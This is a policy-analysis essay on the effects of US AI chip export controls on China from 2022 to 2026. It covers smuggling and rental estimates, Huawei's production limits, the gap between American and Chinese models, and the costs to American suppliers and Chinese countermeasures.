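The flaw in the first rule had a large effect. In about a year, Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s equivalent to roughly 155,000 H100s, two and a half times what they had bought in the two years before the rule.

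The 2023 limits had a bigger effect. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s, but these had the processing power of only 224,000 H100s. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models, the same chips match about 1.8 million H100s.

### Smuggling

While the H800 was still legal to export to China, buyers there had little reason to smuggle chips. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China illegally that year.

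CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) gave a much higher estimate for 2024: between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of 140,000. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Some sellers relabelled their shipments as tea or toys. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They then modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small batches from resellers and through front companies that pose as cloud providers to buy in bulk.

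ChinaTalk took that figure for 2024 and added an estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, for a total of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates are closer in the number of chips, with 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumed that more of them were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

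Epoch AI started from prosecutions and press investigations, which together alleged that about 280,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. It then had to guess how many of these reached China and how much smuggling nobody had discovered. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose that half of the 280,000, or 140,000, reached China:

- If outsiders discovered 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is 175,000.
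- If they discovered 25 per cent, it is 560,000.
- If they discovered 10 per cent, it is 1.4 million.

Epoch AI's median detection rate, about 25 per cent, came partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence of the rate for chips. A separate calculation, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sold, gave a median of 700,000.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In 2026 the Justice Department charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers sent to an intermediary. Prosecutors said most of the servers went on to China, but in the indictment they traced only $510 million worth there. The other case is Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia could account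 for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considered it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. They are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Super Micro charges. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices can classify the same goods differently, but accidental differences are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

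Smuggling on this scale weakened the effect of the rules but did not eliminate it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China. Buyers of these chips paid well above the normal price and could not rely on Nvidia for repairs.

### Can BIS find the chips?

BIS had little money to enforce the chip rules. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, compared with about $55 million that BIS spent on enforcement in a year. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on controls on Russia and on AI chips. The agency's whole budget was $191 million in 2025. The White House asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald (2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*) doubted that even this would be enough.

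They examined ten ways of checking on exported chips that BIS could introduce within about a year. Paper records are cheap to check but easy to forge. Visits to data centres work much better, and inspectors do not need to look at every chip. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

That calculation depends on the servers being real. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work, and suggest requiring owners to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice.

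They also gave a high rating to the diffusion framework's idea of locating a chip by timing its reply to a nearby server. The method costs little, but it cannot track a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or in transit, when smugglers are likely to move it. It also does not show who is using the chip over the internet.

Measuring a chip's use would require a meter inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and another four years to get enough of them into use. From 2022 to 2026, BIS enforced limits on where chips could go but had few ways to check their location.

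### Rented chips

ChinaTalk's largest and least certain estimate was that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle was building for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much capacity they rented to Chinese customers, and the identity checks that Biden's officials proposed in 2024 had never taken effect.

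Chinese developers could probably use these chips for large training runs, because the chips in a training cluster need fast links to each other, but the engineers can be far away. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source said Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall if Moonshot lost access, and expected the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more.

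If that account is right, remote access seriously weakened the Biden rules. It also suggests that Moonshot could not get adequate substitute chips inside China, which was the aim of the rules.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

ChinaTalk credited Chinese chip designers with 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for about 700,000. Many of Huawei's chips were not fully domestic, because they contained dies that TSMC had made before the United States discovered the orders.

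SMIC struggles to make large chips without EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting, according to Epoch AI. Repeated exposures with older machines also raise costs and the risk of defects.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. The 910C, its best chip in 2025, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The next one, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. A common formula for yield is:

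yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 per cent of the larger dies will work and about 45 per cent of the smaller ones. Huawei would therefore get 70 per cent more usable silicon per wafer by making the smaller dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei reduced the die size when it began to rely more on SMIC.

Memory was a tighter limit in 2026. Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips that year, with memory from four sources:

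- **Ordinary low-power memory:** 750,000 chips, with lower bandwidth than HBM would give them.
- **Foreign HBM stockpiled before December 2024, or smuggled in during 2025:** 430,000 chips.
- **Chinese HBM:** 240,000 chips.
- **Other smuggled HBM:** 80,000 chips.

The stockpile had held more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million chips, and Epoch AI expected it to run out during 2026. The months of warning before the memory control therefore delayed the control's effect by about two years.

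Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia was expected to ship. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's share could stay around 1 per cent until 2028. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its Chinese supply of HBM in 2028, its share would reach only about 11 per cent.

Other analysts reached similar conclusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and still put its total computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make 800,000 that year. Forecasters had therefore underestimated Huawei's production, but Nvidia was growing so fast that the conclusion held. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend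 Production Ramp* predicted higher output, in the millions of chips a year, but also expected HBM to become the limit.

Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's system. This helps when programmers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

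Biden's rules were only partly responsible for these limits. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and Trump had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Biden's controls on other equipment and on memory made those decisions harder to work around.

### China's share of the world's computing power

ChinaTalk's four sources of supply add up as follows:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
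|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk researcher worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly 14 per cent of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million.

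Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This lower figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Using customs records and counting chips made in China, Epoch AI later estimated that about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

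All three figures put China far behind. Much depended on enforcement, since smuggling and renting together accounted for about half of ChinaTalk's total.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became the best-known example cited against the rules in the winter of 2024–25, when its V3 and R1 models came close to the best American ones. According to the V3 technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about eight weeks, or 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.6 million.

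The reported training hours are plausible. V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a sixth of its top speed at 8 bits. But the cost covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, which DeepSeek's report excludes. Because it is based on a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* puts R1's additional training at less than $300,000, but that excludes the cost of training V3, which R1 was built on.

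The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it to China, so DeepSeek's success is strong evidence that BIS set the 2022 limits badly. That success is much weaker evidence about the 2023 limits, which stopped further sales of the chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Later events support him. Shortages hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to serve large numbers of users. In July 2025 Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek also tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, as Epoch AI recounts.

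By November 2026 DeepSeek was moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Running a finished model on Huawei's Ascend chips is much easier than training one on them, so the move does not yet show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for the largest models. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether it can.

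### The gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 per cent gap in October on LiveBench, a set of standard tests.

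The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it to be about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). But on the tests DeepSeek itself chose, it was level with models only two months old.

CAISI used nine tests in five fields, including two with unpublished questions that developers could not have trained on. It used the results to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4. At that gap, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that DeepSeek V4 had a 50 per cent chance of getting right.

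The choice of test explains much of the disagreement, because an easy test can hide a large difference in ability when both models score near the maximum. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 on one mathematics test, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test they scored 44 and 78.

CAISI is part of a government that wants the United States to lead. The Decoder also objects, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI saw a widening one. But other estimates of the gap in months are not far from CAISI's. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

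The gap then seems to have grown again. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index had recently changed its method, so this 18-point difference cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that the gap was six to nine months. For the whole year, four to nine months is a reasonable range.

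Comparing public models also understates the American lead if American companies keep their best ones private. Some of China's progress may also have come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3. If distillation did help, Chinese companies are further behind in what they can do on their own than the tests show.

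### Failure, delay or adaptation

People who think the controls failed point out that after four years of restrictions, Chinese developers were only months behind their US rivals and had obtained a great deal of computing power through smuggled and rented chips. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that China's progress "casts doubt on the long-term stability of US technological supremacy". On this view, tighter rules will lead to more workarounds and more Chinese chips, and the gap between models will keep shrinking.

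Supporters reply that hardware controls work slowly. Chinese companies trained their 2024 and 2025 models partly on chips they had bought before the loopholes closed, and Huawei was using stockpiled memory in 2026. In *AI American Dream*, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If this explanation is right, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should widen from 2027 as old supplies run out and US companies train much larger ones.

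A third explanation is that the rules slowed China's hardware but pushed its developers towards efficient and open models. A company that cannot serve many users itself can publish its model and let others run it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this by counting forks, the copies programmers make of published software in order to change it. Around major American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. Chinese research also shifted towards ways of using less computing power.

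The timing is consistent with the rules being the cause but does not prove it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule, and developers everywhere rushed into language models. China's government had also promoted open-source software for years. If the explanation is right, Chinese developers should stay a few months behind while using far less computing power. American developers can also copy any efficient methods that Chinese developers publish and apply them on many more chips.

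#### The missing comparison

Estimates of China's total computing power cannot show on their own whether the rules reduced it, because nobody can observe how much China would have had with free access to Nvidia's chips after 2022. Suppose Chinese companies would otherwise have had a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4 million. ChinaTalk's central estimate would put them at 2.8 million, 1.2 million fewer, but the top of its range is above 4 million, which would mean the rules caused no reduction.

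Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed figure for China, according to the Stanford index. With that much more money, American companies would probably have had many more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls. The Chinese government also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, so part of the later shortage resulted from Beijing's own policy.

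Chinese companies spent nearly $18 billion on H20s. At about $25,000 each, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s, with more than three times the H20s' total computing power for training. Some buyers might have spent less, and Nvidia might not have had enough H100s to sell, but the 2023 rule made training on legally bought chips much more expensive.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips provides a new but imperfect test of how much the chip rules limit Chinese AI. Z.ai's next large model was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while losing rented chips would hurt the training of new ones. If he is right, delays to the largest new models in 2027 will be better evidence about the chip rules' effect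 than any delay in late 2026.

### Military use

None of these estimates shows how many chips the Chinese armed forces have or what they do with them. Epoch AI's ownership data groups Chinese buyers together, and the smuggling estimates rarely identify the final user. Procurement notices and research papers can show that a military organisation has a certain chip, as research papers did for China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, but not whether the organisation would have had more chips or better weapons without the rules.

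Tests of models provide indirect evidence at best. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models in preliminary hacking tests (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). That suggests a weakness in one skill with military uses, but China's armed forces may have specialised systems that outsiders have not tested.

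Even in a severe national shortage, military programmes might still get the computing power they need. A programme that needed 10,000 H100-equivalents would use less than 0.5 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, and the government could give it priority over commercial users. The rules could still affect the military by making Chinese AI worse in general, or by forcing the government to choose between military and commercial projects. No one has publicly measured either effect.

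## 2022 to 2026: costs to companies and China's countermeasures

Industry groups' main economic objection to the chip rules was that lost sales in China would leave American companies less money for research. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells. A $1 billion design that sells a million units has to bring in $1,000 per unit to cover its cost, or $1,250 if the company loses a fifth of those sales. ITIF (2023), a Washington technology think tank, argued that the controls would also give Chinese chipmakers the scale to cut their prices and fund more research.

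By late 2026 there was good evidence that export controls had cost many American suppliers money, but little sign that the leading chip companies had cut back on research.

### What suppliers lost when BIS listed a customer

The most detailed study of the costs is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The study examines what happened to American companies after BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List, the Unverified List or a list of military end users. A revised version, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2025), kept the main results. The researchers counted 732 Chinese organisations on the three lists and could match 92 of them to 358 suppliers.

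They measured the effect on share prices with an event study. They estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the wider market, using prices from 150 to 50 days before BIS listed the customer. They then compared the actual return with the predicted one, from ten days before the announcement to 20 days after it. If the predicted return is 1 per cent and the shares fall by 1.5 per cent, the "abnormal" return is minus 2.5 per cent.

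The average result across 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022 was a loss of 2.5 per cent, or $857 million for the average supplier. Across all 156 suppliers, that comes to about $130 billion, the study's headline loss.

The researchers also compared the suppliers with similar companies that exported to China but had no listed customers. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to the others. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level. Banks reduced their term loans to the suppliers, charged them higher interest and gave them less time to repay.

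The suppliers did not find replacement customers. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that these would pass goods on to listed companies. The number of American customers did not change significantly, and neither did the share of customers from allied countries in Asia or the European Union. The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They found new Chinese suppliers, and the foreign companies already supplying them earned more.

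This is good evidence about restrictions on named buyers but only indirect evidence about the chip rules. The share-price events are additions to BIS lists, and most happened before the first chip rule covered all of China. The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value over a few weeks, not lost sales.

Two later papers suggest that the costs spread beyond the banned sales. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that mutual funds that held shares in affected suppliers responded by selling shares in exporters to China. A Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), studied the 2014 controls on exports to Russia and found that affected companies sold less of their other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell.

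### Research spending after the 2022 rule

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tested the claim about research. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, studied the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a share index for the industry, as of September 2024. He used what managers had told investors to decide which companies the October 2022 rule had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before the rule with the two years after.

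Affected companies increased their research spending by 68 per cent, and unaffected ones by 27 per cent. Both groups had raised it by about 30 per cent after the 2019 listing of Huawei. Schumacher found no case after that listing in which managers reported that the controls had reduced innovation.

The 68 per cent does not mean that the 2022 rule helped. One explanation Schumacher offers is that BIS had restricted the chips and machines that AI companies needed most, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. He also mentions government subsidies, the companies' continued access to the most advanced customers and suppliers, and profits large enough to absorb a loss. He could not yet compare patents after 2022, because patent offices take 18 months to publish applications. By choosing companies that were in the index in 2024, he may also have missed some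 that had shrunk.

The two studies are compatible. Suppose a company's revenue would have doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion without the controls, but reaches only $18 billion. It has lost a tenth of the sales it would have had, but can still raise its research budget by 80 per cent. The New York Fed study is designed to detect that loss by comparing similar exporters, while Schumacher's figures mostly reflect the growth. He also studied 30 industry leaders during a boom, while Crosignani and colleagues studied a wider range of suppliers over a longer period. Even they found no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests that companies cut staff before long-term investment.

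Losing Chinese customers could still be reducing the leading companies' research spending, as ITIF argued, because nobody knows how much more they would have spent if they had kept those customers. But the prediction that they would have less to invest was wrong for the first two years.

### Nvidia's losses and growth

Nvidia had more to lose in China than any other AI chip company. The table's revenue figures are from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and its research figures are from *NVIDIA Corporation*, a copy of the company's accounts.

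| Financial year ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

In late 2025, Nvidia began counting revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Older figures are based on where it shipped the goods, so they are not comparable. The China column includes gaming graphics cards and chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad.

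Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the first full year under the 2023 limits, helped by the H20. It fell the next year after the Trump administration required a licence for that chip. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* records a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders the company could no longer use. Sales under the licences Nvidia received in August 2025 came to only about $60 million. Biden's officials had left H20 exports legal, so the write-down was a cost of Trump's decision rather than the Biden rules.

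Nvidia barely slowed down despite the large loss. After the H20 decision, it lowered the top revenue goal used to set its executives' pay from $190 billion to $160 billion, The Energy Mag reports. It then beat the original goal by $26 billion. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia earned $5.1 billion less from China than a year earlier, but $37.6 billion more overall.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, preferred to measure the loss by what the company might have sold. In August 2025 he estimated that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion and growing by 50 per cent a year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025). He was lobbying for access at the time, so the figure is probably generous. If Nvidia had captured the whole market in its 2026 financial year, its revenue would have been about $30 billion, or 14 per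 cent, higher.

Even without the controls, Nvidia might not have had enough chips to supply China. When BIS restricted chips for rented computing power in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue the following year. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said there would be no effect because other customers were already waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the ones barred from China to other customers, but the controls will cost it more if supply catches up with demand.

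### A boom in equipment sales

Under the controls, makers of chip factory equipment at first sold more to China. Chinese factories spent about $28 billion on equipment in 2022 and about $50 billion in 2024. The American company Applied Materials sold $7.2 billion of goods and services in China in its 2023 financial year and $10.1 billion in 2024. Over the same two years, China's share of revenue rose from 26 to 42 per cent at Lam Research, another American toolmaker, and from about a quarter to 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron. ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024.

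Stockpiling explains part of the increase, but Chinese companies were also building many factories for older chips, which the rules mostly left alone.

Sales brought forward reduce later sales. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from 37 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. The two years that Schumacher studied included the boom, so his results may overstate how resilient the equipment companies will be.

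### Minerals, investigations and tariffs

China sold few advanced chips or machines that the United States needed, so at first it retaliated by using its position as a customer and as a supplier of raw materials. The table lists China's main measures alongside the American or allied action that came shortly before each one.

| Date | Chinese measure | Preceding action |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure barred from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker | The 2022 chip rule, and Japan's equipment controls |
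| July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch equipment controls, three days earlier |
| October 2023 | Export licences for some graphite | Revised chip rule, three days earlier |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then an antitrust investigation of Nvidia | Memory and equipment controls, a day before the ban |
| February 2025 | Export licences for tungsten and four other metals | Tariffs |
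| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | Tariffs, two days earlier |
| September 2025 | Anti-dumping investigation of American analogue chips | 23 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List, a day earlier |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including on some goods made abroad | Entity List rule for subsidiaries, ten days earlier |

Timing is the main evidence for these links, because Beijing usually gave other reasons. It said, for example, that Micron's products threatened network security. Micron was a convenient target, since Chinese buyers could get similar memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The company estimated that about half of its sales to customers headquartered in China were at risk, or a little over a tenth of its worldwide revenue.

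Gallium and germanium are used in radar, fibre-optic cables and infrared sensors, and China produced almost all of the world's raw gallium. In 2023 Beijing began requiring export licences, which allowed it to slow deliveries without stopping them. In December 2024 it escalated to an outright ban.

The rare-earth controls of April 2025 did more damage, because carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on magnets made with these metals. China imposed them in response to Trump's tariffs, so the damage should not be attributed to Biden's chip rules, although China had also used export controls to retaliate against those rules two years earlier. The cause of the October 2025 controls is less clear, because they followed an American export control while the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs. In November each side suspended its latest controls for a year. China also suspended the gallium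 and germanium ban but kept the April licensing requirements.

The rare-earth controls also gave China influence over the chip rules. In *Back & Forth 5*, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS said the US reversed restrictions on chips in response to China easing its rare-earth controls. They support export controls and found this trade worrying because it made a security measure negotiable.

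Some companies could not satisfy both the American and Chinese governments. In 2020, Chinese regulators approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, with conditions. They later made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by selling weaker chips in China to comply with American law, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's annual report.

### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

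Beijing also steered its companies away from American suppliers. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry, its third in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. CNA's *Nvidia forecasts higher revenue but warns of China uncertainty* (2025) reports that Beijing advised companies in 2025 to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell it again.

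The H200 met the same resistance. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said Xi had not agreed to the purchases because he wanted to develop China's own chipmakers. Nvidia took $400 million in charges over six months for unsold stock, according to *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

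Washington had approved these sales, so the immediate cause of the loss was Chinese policy. Analysts disagree about whether the American controls caused that policy. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that they made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and better coordinated. Another CSIS report, described by Export Compliance Daily (2024), objects that critics treat Chinese strategy as if it depended mainly on American actions. It argues that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, China would buy them and copy them as fast as it could.

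Both can be right, since the rules gave private buyers a new reason to support a policy that Beijing already had.

### Were the costs foreseeable and proportionate?

The costs to American companies were foreseeable. Nvidia had estimated its possible losses before the first public rule, and the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked for narrower enforcement alongside allies. China's retaliation was also foreseeable, though its form and timing probably were not.

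Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study and is the economist in the CSIS exchange, calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" if the aim is to keep leverage over China. He argues that they hurt the companies whose technology they are meant to protect and push China towards technological independence. He also doubts that subsidies would repair the damage, because the money might go to inefficient companies such as Intel.

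Girishankar and Borman accept that the controls reduce profits, but they think American companies' position against their competitors is the better measure. They see a larger danger in a Chinese industry that catches up sooner and then undercuts American companies around the world. They acknowledge that the time gained is valuable only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate.

In *Decoupling Risks*, an ITIF study, Long (2025) modelled a complete and sudden end to American chip sales to China. American companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain $62 billion between them and mainland Chinese companies $9 billion. The actual rules are much narrower, so the $77 billion is not an estimate of their cost. But the split suggests that American companies would at first lose far more business to companies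 in allied countries than to Chinese ones, which strengthens the case for joint controls.

The largest companies could afford the costs up to 2026. Nvidia more than doubled its research spending in two years while China's share of its revenue halved, so the prediction that the rules would leave it short of research money has not come true so far. The objection is stronger for smaller suppliers that lost Chinese customers and had no AI boom to make up for the lost sales. It could also become stronger for the largest companies. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that a shrinking share of the Chinese market could weaken American companies over time, and neither the New York Fed study nor Schumacher's covers a long enough period under the chip rules to test that.
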